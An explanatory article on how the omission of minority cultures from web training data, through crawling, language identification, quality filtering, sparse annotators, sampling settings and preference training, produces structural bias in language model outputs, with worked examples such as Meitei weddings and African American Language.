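# How AI training data that omits minority cultures produces structural bias

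## Cultures, training data and bias

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use those patterns to write. Some cultures appear often in the training text and others hardly at all, and this gap matters most when a request doesn't specify a culture. For example, the request "Describe a wedding" names no country, religion, class or period. To answer it, the model has to fill in who conducts the ceremony, what the couple wear, whether they or their families chose the match, how long the celebrations last, and what the guests eat and when. An answer with a white dress, an exchange of rings and a first dance would fit many real weddings, but it would leave out most of the ways people marry even though the request didn't call for that choice.

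Stories set in a particular culture can also get details wrong in ways that few readers from elsewhere would notice. For *TALES* (2025), a study of cultural content in stories written by language models, annotators marked whatever looked wrong to them. One annotator commented on a story's wedding feast, noting that feasts usually come last in weddings of the Meitei, a people who live mainly in the Indian state of Manipur. Another story placed the Sankranthi festival's bonfire at sunset, but it is lit early in the morning on the first day.

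### How developers build a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages: collecting and cleaning the data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, and release. Outsiders can rarely see much of the first stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents that stage step by step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute that publishes the training data along with the models.

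Most AI developers use some form of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is not a random sample of the internet. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the crawl grew out of a crowdsourced list of starting addresses from 2008, and that it favours wikis, news sites and blogs and is heavily weighted towards English.

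Filtering then removes most of the material. The Olmo 3 collection began with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, and documents full of symbols or repetition. A small program predicted each document's language, and only documents containing English text were kept. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the total to 9.7 billion.

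The remaining text went through a quality filter, a rule or program that decides which collected texts to keep. For this filter, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from a set of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations posted on an online forum. The more a document resembled that set, the higher its score. In one example of how the scores determine the training data, the bottom 40% of documents are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

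A web page about Meitei weddings, written in Meitei, would fail the language check. The same page in English would pass, and its fate would then depend on how closely its prose resembled a forum explanation or a chatbot's answer. Whether the account was accurate, or the only one of its kind, would make no difference to the score. (Olmo 3 is an English-language model by design. A multilingual model could keep the Meitei page, provided its language detector recognised Meitei.)

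The Olmo team also chose what share of its training data each topic would get. It trained many small models on different blends of topics and picked the blend predicted to do best on tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and question answering. That blend had a far larger share of science and software than the raw web does.

The finished pretraining corpus contained about 5.93 trillion tokens, roughly three quarters of them from web pages. A token is a word or piece of a word from the fixed list a model uses to process text. Frequent words usually get their own token, so a common English word like "wedding" is probably a single token, while "Luhongba", the Meitei wedding ceremony, is probably split into several.

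Pretraining is practice at guessing the next token. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token on its list a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make this quantity small:

loss = − Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token that came next at position t, p is the probability the model gave it after seeing the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the training text. A confident wrong guess adds a lot to the loss, while a confident right one adds almost nothing. Each appearance of a token adds one term to the sum, so a custom described on a million pages contributes far more terms than one described on fifty, regardless of how many people practise each.

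Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues text. Given "Describe a wedding", it might well continue with another essay question. Post-training teaches it to answer requests. Developers first train it on examples of requests with good replies, then on preferences, usually pairs of replies in which a person or another AI model has judged one better. Many add a round that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as mathematics problems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows most of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports using 2.1 million examples in the first step and 150,000 pairs in the second.

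Post-training uses very little data compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the data used to pretrain one model. But post-training shapes how a model replies to people, and the judgements in that data can come from a handful of people. Ziems and colleagues report, for instance, that Peking University hired 28 annotators to build PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of preferences about safe and helpful replies. If a chatbot keeps describing the same kind of wedding, the cause may be the web text, the annotators, or both. The filters, web search and other software that companies add to models can also affect the replies.

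### Culture, and who counts as a minority

Culture covers the language, customs, values and knowledge that people learn as members of a group, including how to greet an elder or what to cook for a funeral. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, observes that research on language processing rarely defines the word. Researchers use a proxy for culture that is easier to record. Of the 90 papers in the survey *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, reviewed more than 375 papers and found that people who build cultural datasets still rely more on coarse proxies than on established social science frameworks.

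Researchers use language and country as proxies for culture mostly for practical reasons. Software can label a billion documents by language, and international surveys sort their respondents by country, but nobody has labelled the web by community. Chakraborty and colleagues say this approach may trade depth and precision for scale and convenience. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats such proxies as partial indicators of culture, useful as long as nobody mistakes them for the whole.

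Using language as a proxy for culture can leave minority cultures out of a study entirely, which is worse than measuring them imprecisely. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that a language can represent its dominant culture, an assumption that much other work leaves unstated. French then represents France, although people in Senegal also write in French. The same paper notes that Egyptians may give their opinions online in English, in which case their views are counted under another culture. A study that makes this assumption can compare French speakers with Arabic speakers, but it excludes the Senegalese from the start. Using country as the proxy has a similar weakness, since a national average can hide every minority in the country.

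International law has no agreed definition of "minority". The United Nations' *About minorities and human rights* (2005) defines a minority as a group with a common culture, religion or language that makes up less than half of a state's population. An older definition, which Francesco Capotorti drew up in 1977 as a UN special rapporteur, requires both smaller numbers and a "non-dominant position". But a group can be non-dominant without being smaller. The United Nations' *Minority Rights* (2010) gives the example of Black South Africans under apartheid, who were most of the population but held a minority-like position. It adds that a group can be the majority in a country and still be non-dominant in one of its regions.

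Official recognition does not settle who counts as a minority. According to *Who Are Minorities?*, a training page from the United Nations System Staff College, parts of Europe long refused to recognise the Roma as a national minority because they had no territorial homeland. The page emphasises self-identification, alongside shared traits such as language or religion.

None of these definitions includes how much a group has written online, which may matter more for a language model than population or political standing. The Javanese are the largest and an influential ethnic group in Indonesia, and their language has tens of millions of speakers. Yet Javanese text makes up only a minute part of mC4, a large web corpus covering 101 languages. The Meitei are the largest community in Manipur but a very small one in India, and their share of an English-language crawl of the web is smaller still.

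Here, a minority culture is the language, customs and shared knowledge of a group with less power or fewer members than the dominant group in its society or online. The dominant culture is the one whose language, norms and institutions make up most of the data in question. It varies between datasets, so a contrast between "the West" and everyone else is inadequate. American culture will probably dominate an English corpus. It will not dominate a Hindi corpus, which can still leave out India's smaller peoples just as thoroughly.

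### Skew, bias and discrimination

People often use "bias" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Data is statistically skewed when some groups take up more of it than others. Whether a corpus counts as skewed depends on what it is compared with, because it can reflect the internet accurately without reflecting the world accurately. English, for example, is over-represented in Common Crawl relative to the number of people who speak it, but perhaps much less so relative to what people publish on the web.

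In the narrower sense, a model is biased when its outputs regularly depart from some standard in the same direction. The standard might be the facts about a custom, the make-up of a population, or equal quality of service for all users. Two researchers with different standards can disagree about whether the same thousand wedding descriptions are biased.

Discrimination occurs when members of a group end up worse off than others in connection with their membership. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it requires intent, or even an identifiable person who discriminates.

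Any of these can occur without the others. Developers can train a model on skewed text and correct much of the effect in post-training. They can also start from a balanced corpus and introduce bias through 28 annotators with similar tastes. A story that puts the feast at the wrong point in a Meitei wedding is biased if such errors mainly affect small cultures, but a reader who is merely amused by the mistake has hardly suffered discrimination. An employer can also use a model with faultless outputs to discriminate.

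Structural bias is a systematic advantage for one group that arises across the parts of a system rather than from one decision. It could arise in the pipeline above if one engineer chooses a web archive because it is large, another keeps the English text because the product is in English, and a third rewards prose that resembles good chatbot answers. Each choice has a sensible reason, but together they may leave the Meitei wedding almost absent from the model.

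Researchers distinguish between representational and allocative harm. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, or from its failure to portray the group at all. Dhingra describes one form, in which prompts that do not specify identity repeatedly produce text about majority populations, so that minorities disappear from the model's output. Allocative harm occurs when a group loses out on goods, services or opportunities. Ziems and colleagues cite research in which language models were more likely to suggest less prestigious jobs for speakers of marginalised dialects. An employer who relied on such a model could reject a candidate without either of them knowing that dialect had played a part.

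One kind of harm can lead to the other if a distorted picture of a group influences decisions about its members. Ziems and colleagues also list quality-of-service harm, which is worse performance for some users than for others. It falls somewhere between the two, because a poor answer can insult a user, deny them an opportunity or merely annoy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

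### From omission to disadvantage

The argument that missing cultures produce structural bias is a chain of four claims:

1. **Omission.** A culture is absent or nearly absent from the training data, whatever the cause.
2. **Default.** When a prompt leaves the culture, place or language variety open, the model fills the gap from the dominant culture.
3. **Apparent universality.** The answer carries no cultural label, so a local norm looks like the general one.
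4. **Disadvantage.** People from the missing culture are worse off as a result.

Omitting minority cultures from training data could plausibly produce structural bias, but each step in that explanation needs its own evidence. Counting documents can show that a culture is missing from the data, but not what the model will write. To find out whether a model defaults to particular cultures, researchers have to give it open-ended requests many times and compare the answers. To attribute that default to the omission, they also have to rule out post-training and the language of the prompt as causes, ideally by changing the data and retraining the model.

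Whether a custom appears universal depends on the wording and the reader. "The bride wears white" and "At a typical American wedding, the bride wears white" describe the same custom, but the second version doesn't make it seem universal because it identifies whose custom it is. Disadvantage is the hardest part to show because the outputs alone cannot establish it. Someone has to follow the people affected and find out who got the interview, whose essay received the lower mark, and who gave up on the system because its answers were useless.

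## How minority cultures drop out of training data

A minority culture can drop out at six points between its members' daily lives and a chatbot's replies:

1. People pass the knowledge on by speech, or keep it private.
2. They write little about it online, or write in a larger language.
3. The crawler doesn't reach the pages.
4. Software mistakes the language for another one.
5. A filter removes the text.
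6. Few or none of the annotators in post-training come from the culture.

### Knowledge that never becomes web text

People learn much of what they know about weddings, burials and harvests by taking part in them. A Meitei aunt who knows when the feast should come has little reason to publish that knowledge, because the people who need it are there with her. Other knowledge is written down or recorded where crawlers can't reach it, such as in voice messages and closed family groups. Some communities also restrict ceremonial knowledge, and may be content for chatbots not to have it.

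Nobody can directly measure how much of minority cultures is missing from training data, because the missing material was never collected. The number of languages online gives a rough idea. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but only a few hundred appear on web pages.

Publishing also takes money and skill. In low-income countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15% of an average person's total budget, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank data story by Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026). Fewer than 5% of people in these countries used basic digital services such as email and web search in 2023.

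People who do write online may choose a bigger language than their own. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, yet only about one in 10,000 pages in Common Crawl is in Tagalog. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, attributes this to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. A Filipino wedding blog in English still describes Filipino customs, so Tagalog's tiny share of the pages doesn't prove that Filipino culture is equally scarce in them.

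### Language shares in 2026

Burkert and colleagues list each language's share of Common Crawl in March 2026 next to its number of speakers. In the selection below, the last column is each share multiplied by the 2.19 billion pages that Common Crawl (2026) collected in April, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
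| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | 600 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 970 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 100 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 40 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 1,400 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 13 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 2,200 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 3 |
| Assamese | 23.6 | 0.004% | 4 |
| Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001% | 2 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 6 |

Basque and Tamil have the same share, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. Basque speakers are a minority in both Spain and France, but they live in rich countries, and in Spain they have a regional government, schools and broadcasters that use the language. Small size alone does not keep a culture off the web. Conversely, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that the main languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions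 of speakers.

Representation varies widely even among non-Western languages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of pages with its share of the world's speakers. Japanese and Chinese each had 5.6% of the pages, but Japanese had 1.5% of the speakers and Chinese had 14.3%. A language can also dominate its own country and still be scarce in Common Crawl. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset of text and images in Indian languages, puts Hindi's share at about 0.2%.

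The shares change slowly. English had 40.6% of the July 2026 crawl, and Arabic again had 0.65% (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*).

These percentages count only the primary language of each HTML page, according to Common Crawl's statistics page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. A detector that can identify 160 languages guesses the primary language, so text in any other language gets a wrong label or none. Burkert and colleagues add that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Tigrinya and Assamese. The figures also contain no information about minorities who write in a majority language.

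### Pages the crawler does not reach

A web crawler starts from a list of known addresses and follows the links it finds there. Common Crawl's crawler skips sites whose owners ask not to be crawled, and it limits how much it takes from any one site. It can easily miss sites that few others link to, which probably include many community websites in small languages.

*Infini-News* (2026), an index of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news collection, shows that for some rarely published languages, the crawler found only one suitable publisher in some months and none in others. In a month with one publisher, the collection's news in that language is limited to the stories that outlet chose to publish.

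Since October 2024, Common Crawl has tried to reduce its lean towards English by asking volunteers for web addresses in other languages. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation, reported 266 contributions from 67 people, which added more than 4,700 addresses. That is very few compared with the 43.2 million hosts in the April 2026 crawl, although one good starting address can lead a crawler to many linked pages.

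### What language identification gets wrong

Developers usually sort or discard web pages based on what language a program guesses they are in. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate those guesses are on real web text. More than 80 annotators, mostly language researchers working in their own languages, labelled 373,230 lines from Common Crawl and a related dataset, covering 109 languages and varieties. The team then ran eight popular language detectors on those lines.

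The study scores detectors by F1, which combines how much of a language's text a detector finds with how often its label is right. A perfect score is 100. GlotLID, the detector with the widest coverage, averaged 94 on professionally translated sentences and 60 on the web text. Some of that drop came from languages GlotLID doesn't cover, which count as zero, but its score also fell from 96.5 to 68.6 on the languages it does cover.

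The cause lies partly in the detectors' training data. For most rare languages, most available text is religious, chiefly Bible translations. A detector trained on a language only through scripture then has to recognise it in a forum post or a football report. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite earlier work showing that GlotLID tends to pick out religious text when it sorts mixed web pages. A corpus built with such a tool could therefore include a minority culture's sermons but omit everyday writing such as jokes.

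Language detectors also put the wrong text into small collections. In one example from Common Crawl's announcement of the *CommonLID* benchmark (2026), a detector labelled an English reference to an article about Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. A detector also labelled a French form for rating accommodation as Maltese.

Even a very low error rate can fill a rare language's collection with text in other languages. GlotLID's average false positive rate across 1,351 languages was 0.006%, so it wrongly gave a particular label to about six in every 100,000 lines in other languages. At that rate, a crawl of 2.19 billion pages would include around 130,000 pages wrongly labelled as Guarani, an indigenous language of Paraguay. By the shares above, the crawl holds only about 22,000 Guarani pages. The real number of errors would differ because the test lines don't have the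 same mix of languages as the web.

Even people cannot always tell where one language ends and another begins. More than half of the disagreements between two annotators labeling the same line were over kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian. The team also used a detector to remove stray English lines from the benchmark, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Irish, Shona and two other languages because the detector mistook them for English too often.

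Larger models did not solve the problem in this study. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, scored 67 on a set of African languages, while the much smaller GlotLID scored 91.

The benchmark probably understates the difficulty. A speaker of a rare language might search a random sample for years without finding a line of it, so the researchers could offer annotators only text that an existing detector had assigned to some language. Some volunteers at the annotation events had very little to label. Pages that no detector can recognise are missing from both the benchmark and the corpora.

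### Filters and the meaning of "quality"

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what filters had removed from C4, a widely used English corpus made from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. C4's makers had deleted every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

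Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned.

The study also looked at where the pages came from. Just over half of a sample were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. (Websites often rent servers abroad, so this is weak evidence about who wrote them.)

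Later filters used a model of good writing instead of lists of forbidden words. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested the kind of filter used for OpenAI's GPT-3 on articles from high school newspapers across the United States. The filter favoured text resembling sources such as Wikipedia, books and news. It was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

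*AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to the wider web. The researchers extracted people's interests, social roles and locations from 10.3 million passages in which website creators describe themselves. They then ran ten quality and English-detection filters on the creators' pages. Some quality filters favoured certain topics regardless of how well the pages were written, and English detectors missed English pages from some parts of the world.

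### African American Language in twelve corpora

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Many but not all African Americans speak it, as do some other people. It is a useful test case because its speakers live in a rich country with plenty of internet access, so poverty and poor connections explain less of the gap in training data than they would for Tigrinya. Tables of language shares count AAL as English, so they can't show how much of the data is in AAL.

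In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for AAL in 12 openly available, mostly English corpora. They used the C4 study's dialect classifier, which was trained on US census data and tweets with known locations. It estimates how likely a document's language is to align with various demographic groups, and the team counted a document as AAL if that was the most likely category. For the four corpora with more than 3 billion documents each, they analysed a 250-gigabyte sample.

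African American Language (AAL) was scarce in every corpus. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, had the lowest share, at 0.0009% of documents. C4 had 0.07%. RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection meant for experiments with filters, had the highest share, at 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. Roughly one American in eight is Black. That isn't the right target for a corpus with writers from many countries, but no reasonable adjustment would lower the expected share to a few documents in 10,000.

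FineWeb-Edu and RedPajama-v2 differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to filtering alone. C4 allows a cleaner comparison because it exists both with and without the word-list filter. The filter reduced the number of documents classified as African American Language (AAL) from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8%.

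Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics then checked the classifier by reading 1,054 of the C4 texts it had flagged. Where the classifier put the probability of AAL at 50–60%, they found identifiable features of AAL in 45% of the texts. Where it put the probability above 90%, they found them in only 23%. Many of the classifier's mistakes were lists of search terms and the names of rappers.

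This makes the already tiny shares look too high. But a classifier trained on tweets may also miss AAL in longer documents, and nobody has counted those misses. The percentages are therefore evidence that AAL is very rare in these corpora, but they aren't precise estimates.

Much of what remained was a poor guide to how AAL speakers talk. The annotators judged that 51% of the texts with AAL features in the filtered version of C4 were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to come from a human writer. Others came from company social media accounts, one of which told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below." About 12% of the flagged documents shared runs of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but not a record of ordinary conversation.

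The annotators also rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to produce. These figures are much less reliable. The three annotators agreed substantially on whether a native speaker had written a text, but their agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance. Deas and colleagues take this disagreement as a reason to involve more AAL speakers in building models. It also means that one or two people cannot settle what their community finds demeaning.

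The team ran 16 automated filters on texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen, including language and toxicity filters, were more likely to remove documents classified as African American Language (AAL) than documents classified as White Mainstream English, the study's term for the variety associated with White Americans. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so a filter modelled on Wikipedia does not always remove AAL more often.

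This last test used documents that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and in C4 that was the range where annotators found AAL features least often. Some of the "AAL" that the filters rejected may well have been keyword spam. The same doubt applies to the 42% in the earlier C4 study, which used the same classifier.

A separate experiment used texts from sources associated with AAL. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than tweets or song lyrics, so everyday speech doesn't seem to be the kind of AAL they reject most. But such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. If so, the first routes in the list, speech and missing web text, are the more important ones for AAL.

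### Too few annotators in post-training

A culture can have plenty of text and still be missing from the people or examples that teach a model how to reply. Persian, for example, made up 0.70% of Common Crawl in July 2026, slightly more than Arabic, and one Persian corpus alone holds 72.9 billion tokens. But Mortazavi and colleagues reviewed 34 Persian text resources and concluded that the language is short of annotation rather than text. The gaps they list include preference data and material in varieties other than standard Iranian Persian.

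This evidence is indirect because it shows only that public data is lacking, and a company may have private data or hire its own annotators. To establish the effect on a model, researchers would need to know who its annotators were and compare the results with those from a different group of annotators.

Recruiting annotators can be hard even for a project that sets out to include small languages. Only 13% of the lines in CommonLID had more than one annotator, and for many languages the organisers found just one volunteer. A developer who recruits from a general pool of workers will probably find fewer. If a preference dataset had only one Meitei annotator, that person's tastes would stand in for those of all Meitei people.

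### Absence and distorted presence

A culture is absent from a corpus if the corpus contains little or nothing by or about its members, and distorted if the material comes from a narrow or misleading set of sources. Both problems affect AAL in C4. The corpus contains very little AAL, and a good part of it is lyrics, adverts and imitation.

Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in north-western China, is another example. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media articles in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. State outlets, most of them under government control, supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 6.8% of the Khmer pages. They supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, because there is so much other text in Chinese. Gaps in the crawl and the filtering may explain part of this pattern, since losing independent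 Uyghur websites would raise the state share even if no government published more.

Counting pages cannot detect this kind of distortion and can even hide it. If the number of Uyghur pages doubled because a state news agency put its archive online, the language would look better represented, but the corpus would contain no more of what Uyghurs say to one another. Similarly, Bible translations may be excellent evidence of a language's grammar but contain nothing about how its speakers marry.

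### How omission happens without a decision to exclude

Some omissions are deliberate, as when governments censor websites or the makers of an English-language model leave out other languages. But a minority culture can also drop out of training data even when everyone involved wants to keep it. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026), Common Crawl's executive director, lists among the foundation's values that its data should represent the languages, communities and cultures of the open web. Even if the foundation fully achieved this, its archive would have the same gaps as the open web.

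Small differences between steps also add up. Suppose that four steps in a row each keep 95% of the pages from a dominant culture and 80% of those from a minority culture. The amount of minority text relative to dominant text then changes by a factor of

(0.80 / 0.95)⁴ ≈ 0.50

so the minority's already small share is roughly halved. An engineer checking any single step would see that it keeps most of the minority pages and might reasonably approve it. Real steps can be harsher. By the figures in the C4 study, the word list alone kept 58% of the documents classified as African American English and 94% of the White-aligned ones, a factor of 0.62.

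The usual way of checking a corpus doesn't reveal this loss. Developers often compare filters by training models on the filtered data and scoring them on standard tests. The Olmo team chose its blend of topics in much the same way. Deas and colleagues point out that these tests, which draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, are unlikely to contain AAL. A filter that removed all AAL might therefore leave the scores unchanged, or even raise them by making room for text that resembles the exams.

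Tests designed to cover more languages can have similar gaps. The grammar test M-GATE includes Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, but leaves out Kurdish, which has two competing standards, two writing systems and no single authority on grammar. A grammar test can sensibly require settled rules, but the Kurds have no state of their own to settle them. As a result, a model could get much worse at Kurdish without its M-GATE score falling.

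## How rarity in the data becomes a default answer

If 3% of the wedding descriptions in a training corpus came from a minority culture, that culture's share of the wedding descriptions a model writes could be far smaller. Later steps can turn a modest majority in the data into near-total dominance in the answers.

### An answer as a mixture of cultures

For a prompt that leaves the culture open, the probability of an answer is a sum over the cultures it could come from:

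P(answer) = Σ P(culture) × P(answer given culture)

P(culture) is the chance that the reply describes that culture's weddings, and P(answer given culture) is the chance of a particular description once the culture is chosen. Suppose culture A has a 97% share and 90% of its brides wear white, while culture B has a 3% share and none of its brides do. The chance of a white dress is then 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0, or about 87%.

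The formula only describes the result, because a language model has no separate step in which it picks a culture. It is useful because rarity can cause two problems. A culture that is rare in the training data may seldom come up, and when it does, perhaps because the user named it, the details may be generic or wrong.

Pretraining doesn't exaggerate the majority by itself. If the model gives culture A a probability of q, its average loss on this choice is

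−0.97 log q − 0.03 log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is exactly 0.97. A perfectly trained base model would therefore describe culture B's weddings about three times in a hundred. The share that counts here is the share among texts that could plausibly follow the prompt. For an English prompt that is mostly English text, so a language's share of the whole web says little about it.

### What sampling does to a 3% share

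To produce text, a system has to pick each token from the probabilities the model gives. Most systems have a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly they favour the likelier tokens. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the software squares each probability, and culture B's share becomes

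0.03² / (0.97² + 0.03²) = 0.0009 / 0.9418 ≈ 0.001

Culture B's share of the answers has fallen from 3% to about 0.1%. At a temperature of 0.7, it would be about 0.7%. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the most likely token, so culture B never appears.

Another common setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and drops the rest. Culture A's 97% is enough on its own, so culture B never appears in the output, even at a temperature of 1.

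This arithmetic is exact only if the choice depends on a single token, such as "white" or "red". *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that ordinary temperature rescales each token separately, which can change the ranking of whole answers. If descriptions of culture A's weddings opened with 97 different words, each with a 1% chance, and those of culture B always opened with the same word, with a 3% chance, squaring would raise culture B's share from 3% to about 8%. A low temperature favours predictable wording, even when that wording describes a less common culture.

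Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. Slocum and colleagues asked a preference-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it kept giving the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4 the stories varied more, but some of them degenerated into non-words and bits of code.

### How preference training can enlarge a majority

In preference training, developers reward a model for answers that raters prefer and penalise it for moving too far from where it started. Slocum and colleagues worked out where this leads when raters disagree. If a share p of them prefers answer y to the only alternative, the best possible solution to the training problem is

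π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × p^(1/β)

Here π₀ is the probability of the answer before this training, π is the probability afterwards, and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds implied by the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer one of them, then at β = 0.1 the odds in its favor become (0.8/0.2)¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the model almost never gives the answer that the other 20% preferred.

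In the wedding example, the formula's result depends heavily on the raters. If they are evenly split, the shares stay at 97% and 3%. If 60% prefer culture A's wedding, culture B's share falls to about 0.05%. If 60% prefer culture B's wedding, its share rises to about 64% and it becomes the default. Shifts in real training are usually smaller, because training usually stops well short of the best possible solution.

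Raters may favour the dominant culture without meaning to. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on prompting models for more varied answers, reports that raters systematically prefer familiar text. A rater who grew up with weddings that had white dresses and first dances may find that a description of such a wedding reads better.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

Other training stages sometimes narrow the range of a model's answers more than preference training does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

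The "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, lost 62% of the base model's variety in the first step, when it learned from example answers written entirely by two other AI models. Preference training removed only another 4%. The "Instruct" version, which learned from a wider set of sources, lost 38% in the first step and another 23% in preference training. Think ended up with 34% of the original variety and Instruct with 38%. Versions that skipped both steps and trained only on automatically scored tasks kept 93%.

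The Think version's answers lost 78% of their variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, where the loss was especially steep. The answers often still varied in wording while their content became more alike, so a user who asks twice might not notice that the second answer repeats the first.

Some of this narrowing is welcome. Dhingra notes that variation is useful when a question has many right answers but is an error when it has only one. On one set of programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the lost variety had come from wrong answers. They did not measure cultural variety directly, and the Think and Instruct versions differ in too many ways to isolate one cause by comparing them.

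*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can also be more varied than the texts they are meant to resemble, depending on the model and the data. Post-training also seems able to shift a default in either direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on conflicts between a cultural norm and a personal preference. After post-training, Llama gave more weight to the preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral followed the norm more often.

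### Creating a default on purpose

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this more directly in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by changing the training. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained one copy of a model towards one end and another copy towards the other, using versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They left all questions about work and family out of the training to test whether the effect would spread to new topics.

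Well before the models had seen all the training questions once, they were choosing the trained side on nearly all the test questions. Although the training used only multiple-choice questions, the models also began to take that side in their own words. This happened in both directions on all six scales, even when the original model had leaned the other way.

The researchers then told the models which side to take. Before the training, the models could usually follow either instruction. As training went on, they followed instructions to take the untrained side less and less often. In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which of two answers matched the requested side. In terms of the mixture, the training made the untrained side come up less often by default and made naming it in the prompt less effective.

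Brief extra training on matching answers to sides restored much of the lost ability but left the default mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, whereas real post-training combines many aims. Their experiment shows that a default can arise this way, but it doesn't show that any particular chatbot's default did.

Training on cultural data can cause a similar problem. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models on answers from 14 countries to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They then asked the models to answer as particular people, described by details such as country, age and education. Training brought the answers closer to those of the real respondents, but it also made the answers of simulated people from different countries much more alike. On a measure of these differences,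 real people scored 37.9, the original models between 17 and 32, and the trained models below 11.

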